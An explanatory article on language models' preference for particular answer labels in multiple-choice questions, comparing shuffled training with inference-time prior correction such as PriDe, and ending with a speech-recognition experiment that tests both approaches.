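# Shuffling answer options in training or correcting selection bias at inference: where to remove a model's preference for one answer label

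## Answer-label preference and the two stages at which it can be removed

A large language model is a program trained to predict how a text continues. People often use one to choose from a list, such as the options in an exam question or several candidate answers. The options usually have letter labels, and the model replies with a letter. Many models favour one letter regardless of the option it labels. Developers can counter this preference during training or each time the model answers. Which stage works better depends on where the preference comes from and whether it ever helps.

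One example is a school science question that asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) puts this question to a model four times, moving the last option to the top of the list each time.

| Rotation | A | B | C | D | A model that follows the content | A model that always answers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
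| 1 | heat | light | solar | electrical | A (heat) | A (heat) |
| 2 | electrical | heat | light | solar | B (heat) | A (electrical) |
| 3 | solar | electrical | heat | light | C (heat) | A (solar) |
| 4 | light | solar | electrical | heat | D (heat) | A (light) |

The last column shows actual answers from Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, a small open model from Microsoft, which answered A all four times. It was right only in the original order, so it would have received full credit on a test that used only that order. The model could still partly identify the correct answer, heat. In the three rotations it got wrong, heat received 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the probability, and the option at A received the rest.

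An answer option's label is its letter, and its content is the text that follows the letter. Selection bias is a model's tendency to choose an option for its label or position instead of its content. Label preference is the part of this bias that favours particular labels across all questions.

A model that favours A may prefer either the letter or the first position in the list, and ordinary questions cannot be used to distinguish the two because A always comes first. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from scientific literature. Over 50 questions, the system chose D 22 times, compared with 8 times for A, 8 for B and 12 for C. D was also the last option, so the same ambiguity applies.

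Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested separately for a preference for the letter and a preference for the position. With gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, an exam benchmark covering 57 subjects, accuracy varied between the four letters with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. When they scrambled the letters, so that B might stand beside any option in the list, the standard deviation barely changed (5.1). When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, it fell to 1.0. This model's bias therefore came mostly from the letters. However, llama-30B and falcon-40B remained strongly biased without the letters, and for two sizes of Llama 2 the bias grew slightly on some tests. In a normal prompt each letter always has the same position, so a method that removes one preference usually removes the other.

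### From probabilities to a letter

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a prompt ends with "Answer:", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The evaluator compares only the tokens A, B, C and D and takes the most probable one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes this as the default way to score MMLU. This method can hide how little probability the four letters receive. In one measurement in that paper, they held only about 0.13 of the probability in total, because the models were more likely to begin a sentence of prose.

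A model with a label preference gives extra probability to one letter, whatever content that letter introduces. This doesn't change the answer when the model strongly favours the content of one option, but it decides the answer when two options are close. Ok and colleagues found this pattern in 41 open models. Between a question whose answer changed with the option order and one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap between its two leading letters about 85% of the time.

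Some companies sell access to a model without revealing its probabilities. The evaluator then reads the answer letter from the model's written reply, and can still reorder the options but can't adjust the probabilities.

### Where the preference comes from and what can change it

One suspected source of the preference is pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which the model learns from a vast body of general text. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that the token "A" may be more frequent in English than "D". Letter frequency cannot fully explain the preference, because Zheng and colleagues found no consistent favourite across models of different sizes trained on the same data.

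The other source is fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that follows pretraining. If A is correct more often than the other labels in those examples, a model can lower its training error by leaning towards A. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) reports that the bias after fine-tuning depends closely on the dataset. In its tests, the same 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 leaned towards B on MMLU and away from B on a set of common-sense questions. The number of options in the training questions also affects the bias. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), models trained on two-option questions chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, although the correct answers there were spread evenly from A to J. Training on ten-option questions brought the distribution of the models' choices close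 to even.

Uneven answer keys are common. In the medical question set used in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), A was correct 32.2% of the time, and the medical model under test chose it 45.9% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that language models also place the correct answer unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions.

In shuffled training, the developer puts the options for each training question in random order and changes the correct label to match, so that no letter is right more often than another and the model gains nothing by favouring one. The developer does this once, and answering a question later takes no extra computation. Measuring the effect of shuffling requires a matching model trained without it. *Maya a1* (2026) reports such a control, which changed its answer on 11.4% of 951 questions when the order of the options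 changed.

Prior correction changes the model's output probabilities without changing the model. The evaluator estimates how strongly the model favours each letter regardless of content, then divides each letter's probability by its estimate for every question. Zheng and colleagues needed only about 5% of the test questions for the estimate, and did not need the correct answers. Some papers call this kind of method calibration.

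Order averaging also works at the answering stage, by asking the same question with the options in several orders and combining the results for each option's content. Four options have 24 possible orders, but the four rotations are usually enough because they place each option under every letter once. They use four queries instead of one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* adds up the log probabilities across the rotations, so a constant preference for A adds the same amount to every option's total and cancels out. A majority vote is cruder but doesn't need probabilities. *PageRecall* used a vote over three orders, and accuracy on its development questions rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, though that gain comes from two changed answers.

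### Accuracy, flip rate and RStd

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes when the options are reordered. A label's recall is the share of questions the model gets right among those where the correct option has that label. RStd is the standard deviation of recall across the labels.

In a hypothetical test, models X and Y each answer ten four-option questions under all four rotations of the options, giving forty answers per model. Model X is right on five questions in every rotation. On one it picks the same wrong content every time, which is an error but not a flip. On the remaining four it always answers A, so it is right only in the one rotation that puts the correct content at A. Model Y gives the same answers as X on the first six questions. On each of the last four it also repeats one letter in every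 rotation, but that letter is A for the first question, B for the second, C for the third and D for the fourth.

| | Accuracy | Flip rate | Recall at A | Recall at B | Recall at C | Recall at D | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 40% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 17.3 points |
| Model Y | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Both models are equally accurate and equally unstable, and only X has a preference for one label overall. Something close to this happens in practice. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering MMLU questions. Its RStd fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points while its flip rate stayed put, at 55% before and 53% after. (Positional skew, a newer statistic, looks only at the flipping questions and measures how unevenly their answers fall across the labels.)

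Every question that flips is answered wrongly in at least one rotation, so a model with 98% average accuracy over the four rotations can flip on at most 8% of questions. Ok and colleagues show that accuracy under any two rotations can differ by no more than the flip rate. The difference can be much smaller, because answers that become wrong when the order changes may be offset by others that become right.

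### Arbitrary and informative order

These measures count a changed answer as a fault, which is fair if the order of the options is arbitrary. In most exam questions it is, since an answer such as "heat" could be listed at A or D without affecting whether it is correct. In other tasks the order is informative. For example, a speech recogniser can output an N-best list, its top N candidate transcriptions ranked from best to worst, where being first is evidence that a candidate is right. A model that favours the first option in such a list is using that evidence, however crudely, and shuffling the list removes the evidence.

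The order of options in exams is not entirely arbitrary. Among 1,140 MMLU questions, Hanna and Feng counted 41 whose correct answer was of the type "all of the above", and 37 of those answers were at D. They also had GPT-4.1 mini score each option separately, without letters or a list, so that it could not favour a position. Its accuracy was still lower on questions whose correct answer was originally at D, at 77.4% compared with at least 83.5% for the other letters. Excluding the "all of the above" questions raised the figure for D to 82.6%. Uneven recall measured in a single order may therefore reflect the questions rather than the model. Rotating the options deals with this because every question then counts once at every letter, although "all of the above" reads oddly at the top of a list.

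### Order effects in recent models

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that llama-30B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D.

Two years later the effect could look negligible. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, compared unshuffled and shuffled clinical questions and found changes of at most 0.32 percentage points for DeepSeek V3 and 0.82 for Qwen2.5-7B. Those are averages over six datasets, and single datasets moved more: with one set of machine-written wrong options, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions from *The Lancet* differed by about three points. More importantly, a comparison of two accuracies misses every change that another change offsets. Hanna and Feng tested the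 same Qwen model under all four rotations, and on MMLU its answer changed on 31% of questions. Their figures for direct answers, without reasoning, are these:

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | MMLU RStd (points) | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge flip rate | ARC-Challenge RStd (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 | 95.8% | 6.1% | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 | 94.5% | 8.4% | 0.7 |
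| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 | 89.4% | 14.2% | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 | 77.2% | 30.0% | 2.3 |

Every model flips less on ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions that these models find easier. On MMLU, more than a fifth of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers are unstable, but the model has almost no overall lean towards any letter, so prior correction would have little to divide out.

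Shuffling has much smaller effects on larger models that reason before they answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the answer options in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. This changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points for six large reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 switched between right and wrong on five questions, about 0.5%, and the least stable of the six switched on 6.2%. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning switched on 25% and 30%, but their accuracy also hardly changed because gains and losses nearly balanced. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, found that shuffling changed accuracy by no more than 0.7 points on 300 medical licensing questions for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the first 100 questions, GPT-5.5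 had gained four points from shuffling, or four questions.

Some of the instability that remains has nothing to do with order. Commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt, so Ok and colleagues repeated one order as a control when they tested three recent OpenAI models on MMLU. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.7% of questions when the order stayed the same and 1.6% when it changed, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order changed (21.0%) than when it stayed the same (16.8%). None of the three showed a detectable preference for a letter. Much of the switching in Ku's small models probably has the same cause, since they gave five identical answers to a repeated question less than half the time.

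Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, that answer with a single letter. On average, accuracy was 16.7 points higher when the correct answer was at the best letter than when it was at the worst. Letting small models reason before they answer does not reliably fix this. In Hanna and Feng's tests, it cut GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU by seven points but did not lower Qwen2.5-7B's.

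## Correcting the preference at inference

Prior correction works on a model that somebody else trained, and it avoids the risk that retraining makes the model worse at other tasks. It adds little computation, and some versions don't require knowing the correct answers. The original probabilities remain available, so the evaluator can estimate the preference again when the questions change, or drop the correction if it does harm. The strength of the correction is also adjustable. Ok and colleagues tried a half-strength version, which divides by the square root of each estimate, and it kept most of the average accuracy gain (0.40 points, compared with 0.47 at full strength).

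The best-known version is PriDe ("debiasing with prior estimation"), which Zheng and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2024. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) adapts it to questions that can have several correct answers, and other researchers have used the same idea for questions about videos.

### How PriDe estimates the preference

PriDe assumes that the probability a model gives a letter is proportional to the label prior multiplied by the content probability. The label prior is how strongly the model favours that letter, whatever option it labels. The content probability is the probability the model would give the option's text if the labels had no influence.

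observed probability of a letter ∝ label prior of the letter × content probability of its option

PriDe also assumes that reordering a question's options changes neither quantity. The label prior includes any preference for the letter's place in the list, so dividing by it removes both the preference for the letter and the preference for its position.

The evaluator picks about 5% of the questions at random and asks each one under every rotation of its options. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over a full set of rotations, each letter labels each option exactly once, so the contents add the same amount to every letter's average log probability. Any difference between the averages must come from the label prior. The evaluator estimates that prior by applying a softmax, which exponentiates the averages and rescales them to sum to one.

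In a hypothetical question with options X, Y and Z, the model's content probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its label prior is twice as large for A as for B or C. The evaluator does not know these values and sees only the probabilities in the first three rows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order X, Y, Z | 0.667 (X) | 0.200 (Y) | 0.133 (Z) |
| Order Z, X, Y | 0.333 (Z) | 0.417 (X) | 0.250 (Y) |
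| Order Y, Z, X | 0.462 (Y) | 0.154 (Z) | 0.385 (X) |
| Average log probability | −0.76 | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| Estimated prior | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model picks X in the first two orders and Y in the third, but the estimate recovers the 2:1:1 preference exactly. Since the evaluator has already asked this question in all three orders, PriDe averages each option's probability across them and selects X, which has the highest mean, 0.49.

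The evaluator repeats this for the other sampled questions and averages their priors into one. Each remaining question needs only one query. Suppose the model returns 0.45 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.20 for C on the next question, and the averaged prior is still 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Dividing by the prior gives 0.90, 1.40 and 0.80, which rescale to 0.29, 0.45 and 0.26, so the answer changes from A to B. If the model had returned 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the rescaled result would be 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15, and the answer would still be A.

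Rotating the options lets an evaluator estimate the preference without knowing the correct answers. An evaluator could instead average each letter's probability in the original order, but if A is correct unusually often, even an unbiased model will give A a high average. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) uses such an average and avoids this problem by estimating it from 100 questions in which every label is correct equally often. Choosing those questions requires knowing their answers.

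### The number of queries

Order averaging over all possible orders takes n! queries for a question with n options, and over the rotations alone it takes n. PriDe asks 5% of the questions n times and the rest once, an average of 1 + 0.05(n − 1) queries per question. For a test of 1,000 questions the totals are:

| Options | All orders | Rotations only | PriDe with a 5% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,100 |
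| 4 | 24,000 | 4,000 | 1,150 |
| 5 | 120,000 | 5,000 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 3,628,800,000 | 10,000 | 1,450 |

However, order averaging takes less computation than the number of queries suggests. The text before the options is the same in every order, so a computer can process it once and reuse the stored result. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, built such a cache and saved up to 54% of the tokens. The saving grows with the length of the shared text. If a question follows a long passage and the options make up only a tenth of the prompt, four rotations with a cache require about 1.3 times as many tokens as one ordinary query, so using PriDe instead would save little.

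### Results from 2024 and later

Zheng and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo and 19 open models from the Llama, Vicuna and Falcon families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday knowledge.

The researchers concluded that the letter tokens were a main cause of the bias in most models, not just in gpt-3.5-turbo. Removing the letters lowered RStd by an average of 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC-Challenge and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA. Changing the symbols did much less for gpt-3.5-turbo, whose RStd on MMLU was 5.5 points with capital letters, 6.8 with lower-case letters and 3.8 with numbers. Instructing it to treat the options fairly didn't help (6.1). For the open models, removing the letters also changed how answers were chosen, because the researchers had to compare the probabilities of whole option texts.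 This method lowered accuracy by between 2.1 and 7.0 points on average, so they advise against removing the letters as a remedy.

PriDe keeps the option letters. The next table gives the average changes over the 20 models when the prompt contained no worked examples. Two of its rows show PriDe with different shares of the questions used to estimate the model's preference.

| Method | Queries per question (ARC / CommonsenseQA) | ARC accuracy | ARC RStd | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA RStd |
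|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, 5% sample | 1.15 / 1.2 | +1.3 | −5.6 | +1.7 | −6.9 |
| PriDe, 40% sample | 2.2 / 2.6 | +2.9 | −7.3 | +4.0 | −8.9 |
| Rotations for every question | 4 / 5 | +5.7 | −8.6 | +7.9 | −11.2 |

With a 5% sample, PriDe achieves about two thirds of the reduction in RStd that full rotation does, but less than a quarter of the gain in accuracy. On MMLU, too, accuracy rose less with PriDe (1.2 points) than with full rotation (4.9 points). A larger sample helps mainly because PriDe answers the sampled questions by order averaging. On ARC-Challenge, averaging on 40% of the questions should by itself yield about 2.3 points of the 2.9-point gain.

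PriDe helped strongly biased models most. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B's RStd fell from 23.0 to 5.5 points and its accuracy rose from 35.8% to 40.2%. For gpt-3.5-turbo, RStd fell from 5.5 to 2.8 and accuracy rose from 67.2% to 68.0%. Llama-2-70B had little bias, and PriDe increased its RStd from 4.1 to 5.7 points on MMLU and from 2.3 to 5.2 on ARC-Challenge. When a model has so little bias, errors in the estimated preference can add more bias than the correction removes.

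Correction mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence, usually to one of its original top two choices. With llama-30B on MMLU, PriDe changed 11.8% of answers. Of these, 31.4% went from wrong to right, 25.2% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong option to another. The net gain in accuracy was therefore small, about 0.7 percentage points.

Later tests on newer models gave mostly similar results. Across their 41 open models, Ok and colleagues found that PriDe raised accuracy by half a point and narrowed the gap between the best and worst letter from 16.7 points to 9.6. When they assigned the estimates to the wrong letters as a control, accuracy fell by 0.6 points, so the benefit depends on estimating the preference correctly.

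Guda and colleagues report much larger gains with three small models on four datasets. On average, PriDe raised accuracy with the options in their original order by 42% relative to the uncorrected models, more than any other method they tried, and lowered RStd by 24%. But on ARC-Challenge, Phi-2's RStd rose from 22.1 to 27.7 points while its accuracy stayed at about 55%.

The size of the preference probably explains much of this variation. Bhatt and Ivanova applied their own correction to Llama-3.1-8B on yes/no questions about short stories, where the model strongly preferred one answer. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 87.9%. On four groups of MMLU subjects, where the model's preference was much weaker, accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.2 points.

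Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, object that correction at inference adjusts the output probabilities but leaves the underlying bias in the model. They are right, and this matters if people will use the model without the correction, though it matters less to an evaluator who only needs fairer answers on a given test.

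### Reusing an estimate on other questions

PriDe assumes that a preference carries over from the sampled questions to the rest of the test. If it also carried over to other tests, one estimate could be used for all of them. Zheng and colleagues had some reason to expect this, because models tended to favour the same letters across subjects. For example, Llama-30B favoured A and B on all three benchmarks. The estimates were also stable whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions.

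To test transfer, they estimated the prior on one of five sets of questions (four subject areas of MMLU, and ARC-Challenge) and applied it to the others. The transferred estimates still reduced the bias reasonably well. Accuracy sometimes dropped slightly when the sets were very different, such as when an estimate from MMLU's science or humanities questions was applied to ARC-Challenge. They advise estimating the prior again when the type of question changes, which takes little compute.

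Bhatt and Ivanova's results are less encouraging. They tested 12 open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, and moved corrections between datasets, related models and prompt formats, changing only one of these at a time. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain from a correction estimated directly in the new setting.

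| What changed | Transfers tested | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9% |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10.4% |

The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a borrowed estimate still helped, while Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether it helped nearly as much as a fresh one. The second standard is hard to meet on tests such as MMLU, where even a fresh correction barely changed accuracy. Averaged over all pairs, a correction from another dataset still raised accuracy by 1.3 points. A correction from another model or prompt format did not raise accuracy and made the answers more lopsided.

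The sensitivity to the prompt fits a 2024 observation that llama-30B avoided C without worked examples in the prompt but favoured C with five. An evaluator who changes the prompt should therefore estimate the prior again, even if the model and the questions stay the same.

The preferred label also depends on the model and dataset when models answer questions about videos. In *Addressing Blind Guessing*, Loginova, Shekhar and colleagues (2024) tested three such models on four datasets, with the options labelled a0, a1, a2 and so on. Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaVA generally favoured a1, the second option, though Video-LLaMA chose a2 more often than a1 on the Video-MME dataset when the researchers left the answer texts blank. SeViLA chose almost evenly among the options on the NExT-QA dataset, even in most of the tests designed to provoke a bias.

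The correction method BOLD estimates the model's prior over option labels without reordering the options. For each sampled question, the evaluator queries the model three more times, once with black frames in place of the video, once without the question and once with the option labels but no option texts. The model can't properly work out the answer from any of these versions, so an unbiased model should spread its choices evenly, and BOLD attributes any unevenness to label preference. It adds the three sets of probabilities, applies a softmax and averages the results over the sample. It then divides the model's normal answer probabilities by that average.

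This takes three extra queries per sampled question, regardless of the number of options. But the researchers got their best balance between query count and results by sampling half of each dataset. That averages 2.5 queries per question, more than twice as many as PriDe uses with a 5% sample.

The benefit again depended on the model. On STAR, a dataset about everyday situations, Video-LLaVA's accuracy rose from 34.7% to 37.2% and the spread of its recall across labels fell by 27%. SeViLA's accuracy there barely changed, from 46.3% to 46.2%. One weakness of the method is that deleting the question may not remove all the evidence for the right answer, because language models can sometimes guess it from the options alone. If some labels are correct more often than others, part of that evidence will end up in the estimated preference.

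Estimates from empty inputs can be badly wrong. Contextual calibration, an older method, replaces the question with filler such as "N/A" and uses the resulting probabilities as the prior. In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by between 9.5 and 14.0 points on the four groups of MMLU subjects and greatly increased the bias. *CalibraEval* (2024) raises a similar concern that, when models judge other models' answers, a prior estimated this way may not match the bias in their actual judgements.

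Batch calibration estimates the model's preference by averaging its probabilities over real questions instead of artificial inputs. It updates the average as new questions arrive, so it can track a changing preference without extra queries. However, it can't distinguish a model that favours A from a run of questions whose right answer is A.

### Preferences that vary from question to question

PriDe's derivation allows each question its own label prior, but the method replaces these priors with a single average, which is why it needs little computation. If the preference differs between questions, the average may fit none of them. For example, if half the questions have priors of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for A, B and C, and the other half have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, the average is 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Dividing by this average leaves part of the preference for A in the first half and wrongly penalises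 C there, with the reverse error in the second half.

If a question's prior were the same in every order and PriDe removed it exactly, the model would choose the same content in every order. In Ok and colleagues' tests, PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged. They could not tell whether the remaining flips came from question-specific preferences, errors in the estimate or a prior that changes with the order. Guda and colleagues found that PriDe nearly tripled, on average, the variation in an option's probability between orders. They object that PriDe applies the same correction to every order, but this would be correct if PriDe's assumptions held.

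PriDe works when the preference is constant. Ok and colleagues added artificial preferences of known shapes to the models' outputs on MMLU, such as a steady lean towards the early letters or towards the outer letters over the inner ones. With its prior re-estimated each time, PriDe removed most of the effect in every case. This suggests that its failures elsewhere come more from how real preferences behave than from its arithmetic.

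An evaluator could estimate a separate prior for every question, but that requires asking each question under all rotations of its options. Averaging over those rotations gives the answer directly, without a prior. As a compromise, the evaluator could use the extra queries only on questions whose leading options have similar probabilities, since a confident answer rarely changes when the options are reordered.

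### Models that hide their probabilities

PriDe needs the probability of every letter, but some commercial services return only text. Zheng and colleagues had this problem with gpt-3.5-turbo, so they approximated the probabilities by sampling 100 replies and counting the letters. PriDe still roughly halved RStd on MMLU.

Sampling removes much of the efficiency advantage, because a question that would otherwise need one reply now needs 100. The counts are also coarse. A letter with a true probability of 0.005 will be missing from most samples of 100, and zero has no logarithm, so the evaluator has to add a small amount to every count before estimating the prior. If two letters have true probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, sampling error alone will often reverse their order, and the correction has the most effect on such close questions.

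## The speech-recognition experiment that compared the two stages

PriDe's results show how much correction helps a model that already has a preference, but not whether shuffling the options in training would have worked better. *Listen Again and Choose the Right Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on the same speech-recognition task, and prior correction produced fewer errors than shuffled training on all nine test sets. The comparison is a side experiment in a paper about ClozeGER, a new method for correcting transcripts, and it lacks several controls that would help explain the result.

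### Word error rate and the ranked list

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate. This is the number of words an evaluator would have to replace, delete or insert to turn the transcript into what the speaker said, divided by the number of words spoken.

A speech recogniser works through a recording by keeping the most probable partial transcripts and extending each one, a procedure called beam search. It finishes with many complete candidates, and the N most probable form the N-best list. Most systems output the first candidate and discard the others, which wastes information. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, *HyPoradise* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that the second candidate had a lower word error rate than the first 14% of the time. When the first candidate had a word wrong, the second had it right 34% of the time.

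Chen and colleagues collected more than 330,000 lists of five candidate transcripts, each with the correct transcript, and fine-tuned language models to write a better transcript from each list. Hu and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this approach. The language model has no access to the recording, so it may "correct" odd grammar that the speaker actually used. The five candidates are also nearly identical, which may draw the model's attention away from the few words that differ. Hu and colleagues therefore used SpeechGPT, a model that accepts both audio and text, and turned each list into a fill-in-the-blank question.

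### From candidates to answer options

The paper's example is a sentence in which the recogniser wavers between "rarely", "really" and "rally". Suppose the speaker said "Think he really needs it" and the recogniser produced these three candidates:

| Rank | Candidate | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | think he rarely need it | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | think he really need it | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | he rally need it | 3 | 60% |

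All three contain "he", "need" and "it", so these words become the fixed text, with one blank before "he" and one after "he". For the first blank, option A is "think" and option B is no word. For the second, A is "rarely", B is "really" and C is "rally". The right answers are A for the first blank and B for the second, which give "think he really need it", with a word error rate of 20%.

Choosing among the options cannot correct "need" to "needs", because "needs" was not among the recogniser's outputs. Hu and colleagues added a post-processing step for such errors, in which a fine-tuned SpeechGPT takes the completed sentence and the audio and rewrites the sentence where necessary.

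Each blank in the experiment's questions has five options, one from each candidate, listed by rank. One blank, from a recording made in a noisy street, has the options "the prime time", "the fine time", "prime time", "fine time" and "primetime", and the right answer is C. Different candidates can contain the same word, so the same text sometimes appears twice. In another question, "dollar" is both A and C, and the right answer is B, "diplomat".

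Option A always contains the words of the top-ranked candidate, so a model that answers A for every blank reproduces the recogniser's best transcript and has the same word error rate as the recogniser.

### How the preference for A arose

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned SpeechGPT, which has about 7 billion parameters, on questions from nine collections of recordings. They trained only added parameters, equal to 0.12% of the model, for five passes through the data. Option A was the top-ranked candidate, which is usually the best one, so A was the right answer to most training questions. In WSJ, a collection of business news read aloud, 75.5% of the training labels were A, 10.3% were B, and the shares kept falling to 3.2% for E.

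The researchers then estimated the model's label preference as PriDe does, by asking it 100 questions from each collection under all five rotations of the options. For WSJ, the estimated prior was 95.7% for A, 2.9% for B and less than 1% for each of the other labels. This prior favoured A over B by about 33 to 1, compared with about 7 to 1 in the training labels.

The next table gives these figures for all nine collections, along with the model's accuracy in filling the blanks before and after prior correction.

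| Collection | Type of speech | Training examples | Training labels that are A | Estimated prior for A | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ | Read business news | 37,514 | 75.5% | 95.7% | 84.7% | 92.6% |
| CommonVoice | Accented English | 49,758 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 82.6% | 91.5% |
| TED-LIUM3 | TED talks | 47,500 | 75.2% | 98.1% | 76.0% | 91.3% |
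| SwitchBoard | Phone conversations | 36,539 | 77.9% | 96.7% | 78.7% | 86.8% |
| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks | 88,200 | 73.8% | 98.1% | 80.3% | 95.3% |
| CHiME-4 | Speech with background noise | 9,600 | 77.6% | 84.2% | 74.4% | 87.5% |
| LRS2 | BBC television | 42,940 | 77.2% | 95.9% | 83.9% | 91.7% |
| ATIS | Questions about flights | 3,964 | 78.4% | 82.8% | 78.9% | 84.5% |
| CORAAL | Interviews with African American speakers | 1,728 | 77.6% | 83.1% | 78.9% | 87.3% |

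The estimated prior for A follows the amount of training data more closely than the share of A in the training labels. LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM3 have the lowest shares of A but the highest priors. The prior is at least 95.7% in the six collections with more than 36,000 examples, and between 82.8% and 84.2% in the three with fewer than 10,000. Perhaps the preference keeps growing as training goes on, although the collections also differ in many other ways.

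On WSJ, the model answered A more than 80% of the time. This is below the prior of 95.7%, because the content of an option often outweighs the preference, but above A's share of the training labels. The model did poorly when the right answer was B, C, D or E.

Without correction, the model was often little better than always answering A. If A is right as often in the test questions as in the training questions, always answering A would score 75.2% on TED-LIUM3, compared with the model's 76.0%, and 78.4% on ATIS, compared with 78.9%. On CHiME-4 it would score higher than the model, 77.6% to 74.4%. However, the test and training questions probably differ somewhat. The uncorrected model made fewer word errors on CHiME-4 than the recogniser, so A was probably right less often in that test set than in training. For LibriSpeech, the training set leaves out recordings that the recogniser had transcribed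 perfectly.

### The effect of prior correction

On WSJ, the corrected answer is A rather than B only if the model originally gives A at least 33 times as much probability as B. Correction raised accuracy there from 84.7% to 92.6%. Across the nine collections, accuracy ranged from 74.4% to 84.7% before correction and from 84.5% to 95.3% after. The average gain was ten points, compared with about one point when PriDe corrects models on exam questions. The preference was far stronger here than in most models that answer exam questions, so there was more bias to correct. TED-LIUM3 and LibriSpeech, the two collections with the strongest preference, gained about 15 points each, and ATIS, with the weakest, gained 5.6.

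Priors this uneven make the correction sensitive to small errors in the estimate. On TED-LIUM3 the estimated prior for D is 0.03%, so after correction an option at D with 0.04% of the probability would beat an option at A with 98%. The estimate comes from 100 questions. When Hu and colleagues varied that number, about 100 were enough for the best word error rate on most of the collections. The large gain on TED-LIUM3 suggests that the estimate was good enough there too.

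The method also assumes that an option's letter is inherently unrelated to its content, which is doubtful for a ranked list. Hu and colleagues use this assumption to justify the division, but they also explain the preference for A by the fact that A holds the recogniser's best guess. Dividing by the whole prior removes the part of the preference that the training labels justified (about 7 to 1 on WSJ) along with the excess. Accuracy still rose, presumably because the excess was so large.

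### Shuffled training against prior correction

For the comparison, Hu and colleagues trained another version of the model on shuffled options. The next table gives word error rates in per cent. "Recogniser" refers to the top-ranked candidate without any language model.

| Collection | Recogniser | Uncorrected | Shuffled training | Prior correction | Shuffled training + post-processing | Prior correction + post-processing |
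|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| CommonVoice | 14.4 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| TED-LIUM3 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| SwitchBoard | 16.4 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| LibriSpeech | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| CHiME-4 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| LRS2 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| ATIS | 7.3 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
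| CORAAL | 29.2 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 |
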